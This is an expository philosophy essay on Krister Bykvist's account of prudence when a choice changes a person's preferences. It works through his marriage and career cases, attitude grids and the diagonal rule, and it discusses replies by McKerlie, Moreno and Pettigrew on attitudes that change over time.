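# Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" and how to judge outcomes that change what a person wants

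## Setting out a choice that changes what you want

Philosophers use "prudence" to mean choosing what is best for oneself over one's life, as distinct from what is morally right. On many accounts, what is best for a person depends on what she wants, and these accounts are hard to apply when a choice will change her wants. The philosopher Krister Bykvist addresses this problem in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (*Utilitas*, 2006).

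In Bykvist's example, you are considering getting married, and you know that you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and being married if you don't. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) explains why. Once married, you would adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and think that yours fell short of them. If you stayed single, you would hold marriage to a less exacting standard, so it would look better than single life.

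The 2007 paper also gives a second case. You are a philosopher who can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life you choose, you will come to prefer it to the other. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, calls decisions of this kind self-confirming and decisions like the marriage one self-disconfirming. Choosing the option you will afterwards prefer to the alternative cannot settle either decision, because both careers pass that test and neither option in the marriage case does.

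Bykvist (2006) asks what it is prudentially right to do when your actions will shape your preferences. He answers that you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, and ignore how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

The conflict here is between two possible selves, only one of whom will ever exist: you with the attitudes you would have if you chose one option, and you with the attitudes you would have if you chose the other. Conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, who both exist, are a separate problem. Bykvist discussed that problem in "The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences" (2003) and returned to it in "Comments on Dennis McKerlie's 'Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time'" (2007), where he conceded some of the difficulties McKerlie had raised for his theory. The work that began with the marriage case continued in the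 2007 paper, written for a collection in honour of the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, and in "Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?" (2010).

Bykvist credits similar examples to Phillip Bricker and Allan Gibbard. (He dates Gibbard's paper to 1992, though it first appeared in 1986.) In Bricker's *Prudence* (1980), a would-be philosopher can take his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, or give up philosophy and drive a cab in New York. He now ranks life in Wyoming near the bottom, and he would still do so as a cab driver. If he moved to Wyoming, however, he would soon prefer a rodeo to a symphony, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a cab driver. Bricker concludes that moving is the prudent choice, because how the man would have felt about Wyoming had he never gone is irrelevant. Bykvist states his own lesson in almost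 the same words. He thinks Bricker lacks an explicit distinction between liking a life and ranking it above another, and much of his own argument relies on that distinction.

### Why preferences matter to prudence

Bricker gives a reason to keep consulting the person's preferences rather than simply ask which life is better. He imagines a man who wanted great wealth above all else and gained it through foresight and planning. An observer who despises riches will deny that the man had a good life, and one who loves them will insist that he did. Bricker thinks both should be able to agree that the man led a prudent life, because the test of prudence is the man's own concept of the good. Bricker leaves aside whether it is rational to be prudent. On his account, the prudent act is the one that actually works out best for the person, even if the person could not have known that beforehand.

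Bricker observes that an agent deciding what to do is also partly deciding who he will become. An instruction to do whatever best satisfies his preferences is then circular, because his preferences will depend on what he does.

In the 2007 paper, Bykvist discusses the choice in terms of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers often take a desire-based theory of well-being to include two principles: something is good for you if and only if you want it, and one thing is better for you than another if and only if you prefer it. The marriage case is a problem for the second principle because your preference between the two lives depends on which one you choose.

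The problem also affects theories that aren't based on desire alone. Endorsement theories hold that a person's good combines some objective worth, such as moral or intellectual excellence, with her own endorsement of it. Some of these theories could let preferences break the tie between two equally worthwhile lives. On such a theory, if married and single life are equally worthwhile, your preference settles which is better for you, and the question of which preference counts comes up again. A theory would avoid this difficulty if it held that a person's attitudes have no bearing on how well her life goes, but few people would want to go that far just to deal with the marriage case.

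### Favouring a life and preferring it to another

Bykvist first repairs the principle about wanting, because you can prefer one thing to another when neither is good for you. He says that he, and probably you, dislike having a headache but feel neutral about not having one. Being free of a headache may bring relief or let you get on with your work, but then you value it for what it leads to, and the principles concern what people want for its own sake. If wanting something were just preferring having it to not having it, you would want not to have a headache, and something positively good would happen in your life whenever that want was satisfied. You could also improve your life, other things being equal, by cultivating wants of this kind in order to satisfy them. Neither conclusion is believable.

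Bykvist replaces wanting with favouring. To favour something is to have a positive attitude towards it, considered on its own. You tend to be motivated to bring it about, to be glad when you think it obtains, or to see it in a good light. Disfavouring is the reverse, and indifference lies between the two. These attitudes are absolute, unlike preferences, which rank one thing above another. Bykvist leaves open whether the attitudes in question are likings, plans or evaluative responses, because the problem arises for all of them.

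Some readers, especially economists, may suspect that only preferences are well defined. Bykvist replies that his theory would still work if we defined absolute attitudes in terms of preferences, following the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. You favour something if you prefer it to a thing you are indifferent towards, you disfavour it if you prefer such a thing to it, and you are indifferent towards it if you are indifferent between it and its negation. These definitions fit his own headache example poorly. Someone who prefers not having a headache to having one is not indifferent between the two, so by the last definition she is not indifferent towards being free of headaches, but Bykvist says she is. It seems safer to treat favouring as an attitude in its own right.

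### The attitude grid

In the 2007 and 2010 papers, Bykvist represents these cases with a table, here called the attitude grid. Each row is a possible self, each column is a possible life, and each number shows how the self in that row feels about the life in that column. Positive numbers mean she favours the life, negative numbers mean she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent. A self prefers one life to another when the first has the higher number in her row.

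| Case | Possible self | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Leads life 1 (Oxford) | 0 | −2 |
| Career | Leads life 2 (Sweden) | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | Leads life 1 (married) | −2 | 0 |
| Marriage | Leads life 2 (unmarried) | 8 | 6 |

The career rows are (0, −2) for the Oxford self and (6, 8) for the fiddler. The Oxford self is neutral about her own life and dislikes the idea of fiddling, while the fiddler likes both lives but prefers fiddling. The numbers would illustrate the case equally well with the careers swapped. The marriage rows are (−2, 0) for the married self and (8, 6) for the single self. The married self dislikes her life and is neutral about the single one, while the single self likes both but prefers marriage, so each prefers the life she does not have.

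We could not work out from preferences alone whether a self likes or dislikes a life. If we add 10 to both numbers in the married self's row, she still prefers being single by the same margin, but now she likes being married. The grid alone does not justify comparing numbers in different rows, for instance to conclude that the fiddler likes fiddling more than the single self likes being single. Bykvist needs these comparisons for his positive view, which compares lives by how much the self who leads each one favours it, but he does not need them to show that there is a problem.

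The grid also rests on several simplifications. Each self holds her attitudes with the same strength throughout her life, and all the lives last equally long. This excludes conflicts over time, and Bykvist grants that it is artificial, since in a more realistic setting a life can be good without the person favouring it at every moment. Her attitudes are towards the life as a whole, including how its parts fit together, not towards her job or her spouse separately. Every cell has a number, which excludes options in which she would not exist and lives about which she would have no attitude.

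### Laundering, and whether it removes the conflict

The last simplification is Bykvist's assumption that all the attitudes in the grid are laundered, meaning that desires that don't bear on a person's well-being have already been filtered out. Few desire theorists think that every passing desire counts, and they commonly include only those that are rational, autonomous, authentic and about the person's own life. Bykvist uses "rational" to mean only that a self's preferences are coherent: she can rank any two lives, and if she ranks life A at least as high as life B, and B at least as high as life C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

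Bykvist argues in the 2007 paper that laundering preferences more thoroughly would not necessarily remove the disagreement between the married and the single self. Even if every possible self had all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends, what she wanted would still depend on her psychological make-up, which the choice changes.

The better version of the suggestion is to also tell each self what would happen to her attitudes. A bachelor who learns that he would not favour marriage once married might well stop favouring it now. Bykvist agrees that this works when an attitude is conditional on its own persistence, as when the bachelor wants to be married only if he would go on wanting it. He guesses that many people now view marriage this way. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred does not think its value depends on whether he will keep favouring it,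 so learning that he would lose his faith in it gives him no reason to drop the ideal.

One could still guarantee agreement by defining ideal attitudes as those of a self who knows all the evaluative facts and cares only about what is objectively desirable. But then the attitudes would not help explain what is good for a person, which would simply be whatever is objectively desirable in her life. Such a self would also be indifferent between two equally desirable lives, so her preferences could not break a tie. I think Bykvist's argument succeeds, mostly because it relies on few assumptions.

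 He does not have to show that laundered selves usually disagree, only that nothing guarantees their agreement.

### An inconsistency

Bykvist argues that the problem is worse than conflicting preferences, because even when both possible selves have the same preference, the link between favouring and what is good for you can contradict the link between preferring and what is better for you.

He states the first link, World-Bound Well-Being, as the principle that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second link, which he calls Dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then the preferred life is better for her. Dominance looks very modest because it applies only when the selves agree, so it doesn't rank the lives in the marriage and career cases.

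Now take a grid with the rows (0, −2) and (8, 6). The self who leads life 1 is neutral about it and dislikes life 2. The self who leads life 2 likes it, but likes life 1 more. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Life 1 is not good for her, since she would not favour it while leading it.
2. Life 2 is good for her, since she would favour it while leading it.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so life 1 is not better than life 2.
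4. Both selves prefer life 1 (0 is more than −2, and 8 is more than 6), so by Dominance life 1 is better than life 2.

The argument uses only the sign of each number and the order of the numbers within each row, so doubts about comparing the feelings of different selves do not affect it.

In the 2010 paper, Bykvist uses a different second premise, that you must prefer what is better for you. Life 2 is better because it is good for the self who leads it, whereas life 1 is not good for the self who leads it. Yet neither self prefers life 2.

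Something has to go, and the 2007 paper contains a separate reason to suspect Dominance. Suppose there are three lives, and the selves who would lead them rank them as follows:

- Self 1: life 3, then life 1, then life 2.
- Self 2: life 1, then life 2, then life 3.
- Self 3: life 2, then life 3, then life 1.

Selves 1 and 2 both prefer life 1 to life 2, so by Dominance life 1 is better than life 2. Selves 2 and 3 both prefer life 2 to life 3, so life 2 is better than life 3. But selves 3 and 1 both prefer life 3 to life 1, so life 3 is better than life 1, which makes the overall ranking circular. Each self's own ranking is coherent, so laundering would not remove any of the three. This is the structure of Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities of coherent voters produce a circular result.

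Bykvist allows that philosophers dispute whether circular betterness is impossible. Even if it is possible, it is of little use to someone trying to choose, because every life on offer is worse than some other. The circle also arises without absolute attitudes such as favouring, so an economist who works only with preferences still has to deal with it. Bykvist therefore keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance, so he needs another way to say when one life is better for a person than another.

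## Choosing whose attitudes decide

Without Dominance, ranking lives from an attitude grid requires another rule. One approach picks a single possible self and values every life according to her attitudes. Another gives each life a score based on several attitudes.

### Letting one self judge every life

The attitudes you would have if you knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well are a natural candidate, but informed selves can still disagree. In the marriage grid, the married self rates marriage −2 and single life 0, while the single self rates them 8 and 6. If the single self wants marriage only on the condition that she will still want it later, the facts might lower her 8 to 0, and then both selves would prefer single life. If her want expresses an ideal, the 8 stays and the selves still disagree. The ideal need not be lofty. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy even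 in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy.

We could give up on agreement and rely on your informed attitudes when you choose. Bykvist (2018), in *Jagträd och välfärd* ("Self-Trees and Well-Being"), asks which of a life's many choices counts, and why your attitudes today should determine how well a later life goes. An unborn child whose possible futures we want to compare has no present choice, and neither does someone who has died.

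We could instead use your actual attitudes, which at least belong to a self who exists. But your choice determines which attitudes those are. If you marry, the actual row is (−2, 0) and single life is better for you. If you stay single, the actual row is (8, 6) and married life is better for you. So married life is better for you only if you stay unmarried. Bykvist objects in the 2007 paper that a life cannot be better for you if it would not be better for you to lead it. In the career case, by the same rule, whichever career you take up is better for you.

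The shifting standard is also hard to act on. Bykvist observes that whether or not you marry, you will have acted wrongly, because the other option will have been better for you. The option you didn't take is always the right one, but it would have been wrong if you had taken it. In the 2007 paper, he argues that the rule also undermines deliberation. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what you ought to do, but a rational person who already believes she will marry has nothing left to deliberate about. Unlike the objection about better lives, this argument depends on a general claim about belief and deliberation.

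One repair is to call an option right if you would not prefer another after choosing it, but neither option in the marriage case passes that test, and Bykvist thinks one of them must still be right. Another repair is to say that married life is better relative to the single self's attitudes and worse relative to the married self's. This is consistent, but someone deciding whether to marry wants to know which life is better for her, and she can't learn that from two relative answers.

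We could instead fix "actual" to the world we are in, so that it no longer shifts with the choice. Suppose you are in fact single. The row (8, 6) then determines the value of both lives, and married life counts as better for you even though you would have disliked it. The standard is now stable, but the single self's attitudes would determine how well the marriage had gone for you, however much it had changed your character. Bykvist thinks this gives up one of the main virtues of a preference-based theory. It leaves us unable to compare the possible lives of a child who was never conceived, since she has no actual attitudes. It also doesn't help someone who is still deciding, because she doesn't yet know which row will be the actual one.

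Another way to choose between the selves is to side with the one whose preference is strongest. This has some appeal as a way of settling a dispute, since the self who cares more gets her way. In the marriage grid, each self prefers the other's life by 2, so the rule produces a tie. If the single self's attitude to marriage rises from 8 to 12, she prefers marriage by 6, while the married self still prefers single life by only 2, so the rule favours marriage. But the woman who follows it ends up in a life she dislikes, when she could have had one she liked. The stronger preference belonged to a self who never had to live with the result. Bykvist concludes in the 2006 article that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do, which excludes rules of this kind.

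### Pooling the attitudes of all the selves

Pooling counts every self's attitudes equally. We add up the numbers in each column of the grid to give each life one fixed value, and the life with the higher total is better.

Judging a life by the attitudes of a person's possible selves requires deciding which selves count. Counting every logically possible self won't work, because for each one who favours a life there is another who disfavours it just as strongly, and their attitudes seem to cancel out. Bykvist therefore considers counting only selves that some agent could bring about, but gives two examples against this restriction.

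If the rows are (−20, −20) and (20, 20), the self who leads life 1 detests both lives and the self who leads life 2 loves both. Each column adds up to 0, so pooling the two selves' attitudes makes the lives equally good, although you would hate leading life 1 and love leading life 2.

In the other example, the rows are (0, 20) and (0, 20). Neither self favours life 1 and both favour life 2, which has the higher total, 40 to 0. A third life then becomes available, and the self who would lead it has the attitudes (50, 5) towards the first two. The totals become 50 and 45, so life 1 is better than life 2. Bykvist sees no reason why this third self should affect the comparison, given that she is no more rational, informed or autonomous than the others.

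A defender of pooling could give extra weight to each self's attitude towards her own life. Doubling that weight fixes both examples. The hated and the loved life now score −20 and 20, and with the third self included, life 2 beats life 1 by 65 to 50. But if the third self favoured life 1 at 100 instead of 50, life 1 would win again, by 100 to 65. Whatever the extra weight, a third self who favours life 1 strongly enough can overturn the result unless her attitudes count for nothing.

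### Subtracting regret

The pooling examples suggest consulting only the self who leads the life being judged. But she has attitudes towards her alternatives too, and someone who wishes she had chosen differently seems worse off for it. We could therefore start with how much she favours her own life and, if she prefers any alternative, subtract how much more she favours the one she likes best.

With the rows (5, 2) and (20, 10), life 1 scores 5, because the self who leads it prefers it to life 2. Life 2 scores 10 + (10 − 20) = 0. Life 1 therefore comes out better, even though the person would favour life 2 while leading it twice as strongly as she would favour life 1 while leading that.

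The scores also depend on which alternatives we consider. In the earlier example with rows (0, 20) and (0, 20), life 1 scores 0 + (0 − 20) = −20 and life 2 scores 20. Suppose we add a third life, towards which the first self is neutral and the second self has an attitude of 100. Life 1 still scores −20, but life 2 now scores 20 + (20 − 100) = −60, so it ranks below life 1. Neither life has changed, and perhaps nobody could have brought about the third one. Life 2 also now counts as bad, although the person leading it strongly favours it, and this contradicts World-Bound Well-Being.

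A more cautious proposal uses regret only to break ties. If you would favour two lives equally while leading them, the one you would not regret is better. Bykvist shows that this leads to a circle when we compare lives in pairs:

| Possible self | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B | Attitude to life C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads life A | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Leads life B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Leads life C | 5 | 15 | 10 |

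Each self favours her own life at 10, so every pair is tied. Between A and B, the self who leads A has no regret, but the self who leads B would rather have A, so A is better. In the same way, B is better than C. Between A and C, however, the self who leads A has the regret, so C is better than A.

Measuring regret against the best of all the alternatives removes the circle. Each self's best alternative is at 15 and each life falls short of that by 5, so the three lives remain tied. Adding an alternative can still change the result, but this is less serious than before, since a tie-breaker cannot turn a life you love into a bad one. This version seems to me only to postpone the question of why an unfelt difference between equally loved lives should matter. Dennis McKerlie makes that question explicit in his criticism of Bykvist.

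### The diagonal rule

Bykvist's own rule uses one number from each row, the attitude of each self towards the life she leads. In the grid these numbers run diagonally from the top left to the bottom right. As Bykvist formulates it in the 2007 paper, life 1 is better for a person than life 2 if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- She would favour life 1, if she led it, more than she would favour life 2, if she led that.
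- She would disfavour life 1, if she led it, less than she would disfavour life 2, if she led that.
- She would favour life 1, if she led it, and would be indifferent towards life 2 or disfavour it, if she led that.
- She would be indifferent towards life 1, if she led it, and would disfavour life 2, if she led that.

World-Bound Well-Being already covers good lives. A life is bad for her if she would disfavour it while leading it, and neutral if she would be indifferent. No single self's attitudes determine the value of all the lives, and the ranking of lives stays the same whichever one she chooses.

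Here are the scores for the marriage and career cases under four of the rules. Under the strongest-preference rule, a life's score is the strength of the strongest preference for it over the other life.

| Rule | Married | Single | Oxford | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest preference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pooling | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtracting regret | −4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Diagonal rule | −2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

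The diagonal rule implies that you should stay single, although you will then wish you had married, and that you should become a fiddler. These answers depend only on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. In his 2018 article, Bykvist uses the rows (10, 15) and (−5, −10) for the marriage case. With these numbers, marrying is the better choice because the married self likes her life and the single self dislikes hers, even though each prefers the life she doesn't have.

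Accepting the diagonal rule means giving up not only Dominance but also the idea that a life can be better for you only if at least one of the two selves prefers it. Take the rows (10, 15) and (−15, −10), where life 1 is a philosopher's and life 2 a pianist's. Both selves prefer the pianist's life, yet the philosopher's life is better by the diagonal rule, because you would like being a philosopher if you were one and would dislike being a pianist if you were one.

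Bykvist uses the rows (−10, −10) and (10, 10) to argue against requiring a supporting preference. Both selves are indifferent between the lives, so neither life has the required support, but life 2 is obviously better. This refutes the requirement as stated, but not the weaker principle that a life cannot be better for you when both selves prefer the other one. The circular rankings that counted against Dominance don't refute the weaker principle either, because it allows all the lives in the circle to be equally good. World-Bound Well-Being does rule it out. If the philosopher's life is good for you and the pianist's life is bad for you, the philosopher's life must be better, whatever the two selves would prefer. A reader who finds the verdict on the pianist unacceptable should therefore question whether favouring a life while leading it is enough to make it good.

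### Comparing the attitudes of different selves

The marriage and career verdicts require knowing only whether you would like, dislike or be indifferent to each life. A life you would like is better than one that would leave you indifferent, which is better than one you would dislike. When you would like both lives, or dislike both, the rule also requires comparing how strongly each possible self favours or disfavours her life.

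Economists often doubt that it makes sense to compare how strongly different selves favour a life. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that one person loves her partner more than someone else loves his. He adds that if Chisholm's definitions are right, how strongly you favour a life is how strongly you prefer it to something you are indifferent towards, so comparing favourings is just comparing preferences. On those definitions, economists who compare the strengths of different selves' preferences already rely on the comparisons he needs, and those who refuse to compare them cannot rank lives about which the selves disagree. The appeal to everyday comparisons is probably the safer reply, because Chisholm's definitions have trouble with headaches.

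The diagonal rule also needs less measurement than its rivals. Pooling and subtracting regret require us to add and subtract strengths of attitude, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must be meaningful. The diagonal rule needs only the order of the numbers. Even if we can't order selves by how strongly they favour their lives, the rule still ranks lives of different signs, but it can't rank the rows (5, 2) and (20, 10), where both selves like their lives.

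We also don't need the numbers off the diagonal, which represent how a person would feel in one life about another. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) makes this point about periods within one life. A child may be too young to understand adulthood, and an adult may be too old to remember childhood. The same applies to possible lives. Someone who cannot imagine being a parent may have no attitude towards that life as a whole, but we can still compare how she would feel about it as a parent with how she would feel about remaining childless if she did.

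Bykvist (2018) uses the deafblind American writer Helen Keller to examine what follows when the strengths of different selves' attitudes can be compared. Suppose the first column is life without disabilities and the second is life with them. Helen's row is (20, −10) if she has no disabilities and (5, 15) if she has them. Each self prefers her own life, and the diagonal rule favours the life without disabilities by 20 to 15. This may seem to imply that Helen should wish she had been born without disabilities, even though she prefers the life she has.

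Bykvist answers that people should care about more than their own well-being, and that Helen could reasonably accept slightly less of it for the sake of her political and artistic achievements. Even from a purely self-interested point of view, he thinks, she should wish more strongly for a good life she can have than for a slightly better one she can't. That argument wouldn't help if both lives were open to her. He also replies that the rule applies only when other things are equal, and that if achievement contributes to well-being, Helen's actual life may be the better one. This defends her preference by appealing to the worth of what she achieved. If the two lives were equally worthwhile, the rule would still rank the other life above the one she preferred while leading it.

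### McKerlie's challenge

In his comments on "Prudence for Changing Selves", the philosopher Dennis McKerlie argues that regret affects how well off a person is. He describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets that he never managed to write a book expressing his best ideas.

It seems wrong to ignore that regret when judging how well his life has gone. Bykvist agrees, but he denies that it needs a separate deduction. The relevant attitude is towards the whole life, so we should ask how the man feels about this career together with the regret. If the regret makes him favour his life less, the number on the diagonal is already lower, and subtracting the regret again would count it twice.

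A similar question arises about two unmarried people who love being unmarried equally, though only one of them would love being married even more. By the diagonal rule they are equally well off, even though one has missed something she would rather have had. Bykvist's reply also applies to this pair. If she is pained by the thought of the marriage she never had, she will probably favour her life less than the other does, so they don't love their lives equally. If they do love their lives equally, her attitude already reflects any effect of her regret. Bykvist was more guarded by 2018, when he called regret a more troublesome objection and claimed only that his rule can capture "an important aspect" of it, provided that attitudes reflect the displeasure of not having what one prefers.

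Now suppose you feel no such displeasure. With the rows (5, 2) and (10, 5), you would favour each life at 5 while leading it, but in life 2 you would prefer life 1. McKerlie suggests that an unsatisfied preference might be bad for you even if you don't mind. Bykvist first takes this to mean that a preference for one life over another is bad for you whenever you don't lead the preferred life. Then even your favourite life would be bad in many respects, because in leading it you would fail to satisfy your preference for the second-best life over the third, for the third over the fourth, and so on. Counting every favoured life you don't lead as a loss has a similar result, since the best life open to you would get worse with each lesser life you also favoured.

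These objections don't apply if the only lives that count are those you rank above your own. Bykvist asks how missing one of these better lives can make yours worse if it causes no unwanted feelings, and he replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad". But on his account favouring can be a plan or an evaluative response rather than a feeling, and a life can be good for someone because she sees it in a good light. If an attitude can make a life good without any particular feeling, it isn't clear why an unsatisfied preference should need a feeling to make a life worse.

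Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, distinguishes caring now about whether you get something from valuing it only in the sense that you would value it if you had it. She is writing about attitudes towards other times in one's life, but the distinction helps here too. The person who would love marriage may simply recognise that she would enjoy it, in which case she has no unmet desire and Bykvist's answer is convincing. If she wants to be married and is not, something she cares about has failed to happen, even if she is calm about it. Bykvist can still insist that she is as well off as the other unmarried person, but his point about felt regret does not support this.

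## Wants that change over time or are created to be satisfied

The diagonal rule assumes that a person feels the same way about her life for as long as she leads it, so it can't be used to judge a life she would love until she was 40 and resent afterwards. Bykvist notes that attitudes can change over time within a life, between possible lives, or both. In the marriage case they change between possible lives, while his 2022 paper considers only change over time.

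Suppose a 25-year-old has to commit now to either political activism or a secure job at 45. Her attitudes at 45 will be the same whichever she chooses.

| Her age when she has the attitude | Activism at 45 | Secure job at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 2 |
| 45 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

Philosophers have proposed three rules for such cases:

- By the present rule, she goes by what she wants when she chooses, which favours activism by 8 to 2.
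- By the neutral rule, she gives both times equal weight, which favours activism by 11 to 9.
- By the time-bound rule, she judges what happens at 45 by the attitudes she will have at 45, which favours the secure job by 7 to 3.

### The case for and against each rule

The present rule fits the usual picture of rational choice. Pettigrew (2018) notes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that, according to both common sense and orthodox decision theory, we should act on what we believe and value. But he also describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is 90. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. Under the present rule, it seems he should pay.

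A defender could reply that Erik doesn't really want his 90-year-old self to go on the rides, and only knows that he would enjoy them today. The 25-year-old may be different, because she may care now about whether she is still an activist in twenty years. Even so, the rule will give her the opposite advice at 45, and at 25 it gives her a reason to stop her later self from switching. Pettigrew's Fernando faces a choice like this. His pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He likes the idea, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. By the present rule he should sign. (Both of Fernando's wants concern other people, so a theory that counts only wants about one's own life might set them both aside.)

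The neutral rule gives the same advice at both ages because the totals don't depend on when she adds them up. Its weakness is that it counts wants the person has given up. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost that desire and is now committed to particle physics. She has to choose between joining her friends' band and accepting a university place to study physics. If her past desire counts in full for all those years, the neutral rule may advise her to join the band, even though she no longer cares about the music.

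The neutral verdict also depends on comparing the strength of attitudes held twenty years apart. If the 25-year-old feels everything more intensely, and we halve her numbers to correct for this, the totals become 7 for activism and 8 for the secure job. The time-bound rule avoids this comparison, since the same self rates both options. It also favours the work she will like when she is doing it. But it gives no weight to anything she wanted earlier, even if she spent twenty years working towards it.

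McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, argues that all three rules face serious objections. He thinks their defenders are looking for a distinctively rational attitude to time, when they should be thinking about well-being. He proposes that a person has more well-being if she approves of how her life is going or responds positively to it in some other way. In the example, she would respond positively at 45 to either option. If only the presence of a positive response matters, the proposal doesn't favor either option, and the worth of activism might decide between them. If the strength of her response also matters, the proposal comes close to the time-bound rule.

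In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's 'Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time'*, Bykvist agrees with most of this. He accepts the criticisms of the present-aim theory (the present rule) and of "the prudential view" (apparently the neutral rule). He concedes some difficulties in his own theory, but also asks whether McKerlie's proposal does any better.

### Which part of a life is better?

Bykvist's 2022 paper starts with an example from Thomas Nagel. When you were young, you favoured your adventurous life more than the quiet old age you expected, but now that you are old, you favour the quiet life more. Bykvist asks which period is better for you. If we say that youth is better relative to your earlier attitudes and old age is better relative to your later ones, we can't say whether your life has improved.

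Bykvist again uses a grid, with times in place of possible lives. The young self rates youth 4 and old age 1, while the old self rates youth 1 and old age 2, so each prefers her own period. Bykvist compares the numbers on the diagonal, which are each self's rating of her own period, and concludes that youth was better, by 4 to 2. He calls this view diagonalism. His main argument for it is that a period can be good for you only if it engages you while you are living through it. If your youth didn't engage you at the time, becoming fond of it later doesn't make it a good youth.

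This differs from the time-bound rule because Bykvist is comparing periods within a life, whereas the 25-year-old has to compare whole lives. He thinks it would be a mistake to value a whole life only by how the person felt about each period at the time, because people also care about how their lives unfold. For example, he would prefer a relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that does the reverse. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life need not equal the sum of the values of its moments.

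Two of Bykvist's cases support giving some weight to attitudes towards other times. In one, a writer finishes her greatest work and falls into a coma just before it is published. She no longer has any attitudes, yet it seems better for her that the project succeeded. In the other, which he takes from McKerlie, an artist who was too depressed to value her achievements when she was young comes to appreciate them in old age. Bykvist thinks this appreciation makes her life as a whole better, though it doesn't make her youth any less bad.

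To explain how both things can be true, Bykvist asks what is good for you when you want something and get it. It could be the satisfied want, the thing you wanted, or the combination of the two. If it is the satisfied want, you benefit when you have the want, even if you get the thing later. Donald Bruckner and Dale Dorsey have defended this view of when you benefit. If it is the thing, you benefit when you get it. Bykvist prefers the combination, which need not belong to either time. It can make your life better without making you better off at any particular moment.

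On this view, which option is better for the activist depends on how much her earlier attitude counts. Suppose her attitude at 25 towards what she does at 45 counts k times as much as her attitude at 45. Activism then scores 3 + 8k and the secure job scores 7 + 2k, so activism is better if k is more than two thirds. Bykvist doesn't set a weight, but suggests that it may depend on how long she had the attitude, how it arose, how valuable its object is, and how closely connected she is psychologically to her other self.

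### Being better off at a time

Moreno objects that Bykvist's question is really two questions: which period is better for you, and in which period you are better off. She imagines that you are given a watch and a ring when you are young and keep both for life. Your young self rates the watch 10 and the ring −5, while your old self rates them −3 and 7. To find how well the two objects together suit you when you are young, we add your young self's ratings and get 5. To find how good the watch is for you over your life, we add both selves' ratings of it and get 7. These two questions are easy to tell apart because the things being rated are objects, not periods of your life.

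A period of your life is harder to think about because it is both a time when you have attitudes and something you have attitudes towards. Moreno thinks the row total measures how well off you are during the period, the column total measures how good the period is for you, and the number on the diagonal measures neither.

Bykvist had already given a counterexample to each kind of total. With the rows (−2, 2) and (−4, 4), both row totals are 0, which implies that you are no better off later, although you disliked your life at first and liked it later. With the rows (−2, −4) and (2, 4), both column totals are 0, so they don't reflect this change either. Moreno replies that each kind of total shows the improvement that the other misses. In the first case the column totals are −6 and 6, so the later period is better for you. In the second the row totals are −6 and 6, so you are better off later.

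This reply works for every grid with two periods. The rise in the row totals plus the rise in the column totals is always twice the rise along the diagonal, so when the diagonal improves, at least one of Moreno's totals must improve too. But one can rise while the other falls. If the young self in the first case looks forward to the later period more strongly, so that the rows are (−2, 6) and (−4, 4), the row total falls from 4 to 0. Moreno then has to say that you were better off when you disliked your life and longed for a different one than you are now that you have that life and enjoy it.

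She would probably answer that hope made the early years worth living, as she does for Bykvist's original case. But the −2 should already include any such effect, as with the regret in McKerlie's example. So Bykvist's counterexample to the row totals seems sound, at least in this stronger form.

Moreno also argues against the diagonal. Suppose your young self really minds that you will own a ring in old age. Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when we ask how well off you are in youth. Bykvist can reply that he does count it, but towards your life as a whole. Their disagreement is then partly about when the harm occurs, which makes no difference to someone choosing between whole lives.

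Moreno's distinction between caring now about whether something happens and only imagining how much one would like it does affect the result. A young woman who loves grapes may say that grapes in old age would be good, but not care what her older self eats. Moreno takes a whole life's value to be the sum of all the numbers in its grid, so activism scores higher, 11 to 9, if the 25-year-old really cares about what she does at 45. If she is only imagining doing each job today, her 8 for activism and 2 for the secure job drop out, and the secure job scores higher, 7 to 3.

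### Weighting earlier and later selves

Pettigrew started from his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He had struggled with it for more than a decade, knowing that being a parent might change what he valued. He took the title of his book from Bykvist's 2006 article, which he says comes closest to what he is trying to do. His method is to give each of a person's past, present and future selves a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities. A self's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much that self values it.

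If the 25-year-old gives her present self a weight of w and her later self 1 − w, activism scores 3 + 5w and the secure job scores 7 − 5w. Activism scores higher if w is more than 0.4. This is the same threshold as before, since 0.4 is two thirds of the later self's 0.6. So in this example, Pettigrew's method and Bykvist's view of whole lives can disagree only about the weights. Bykvist's complaint that pooling lets people who never exist affect the result doesn't apply here, because both selves are real.

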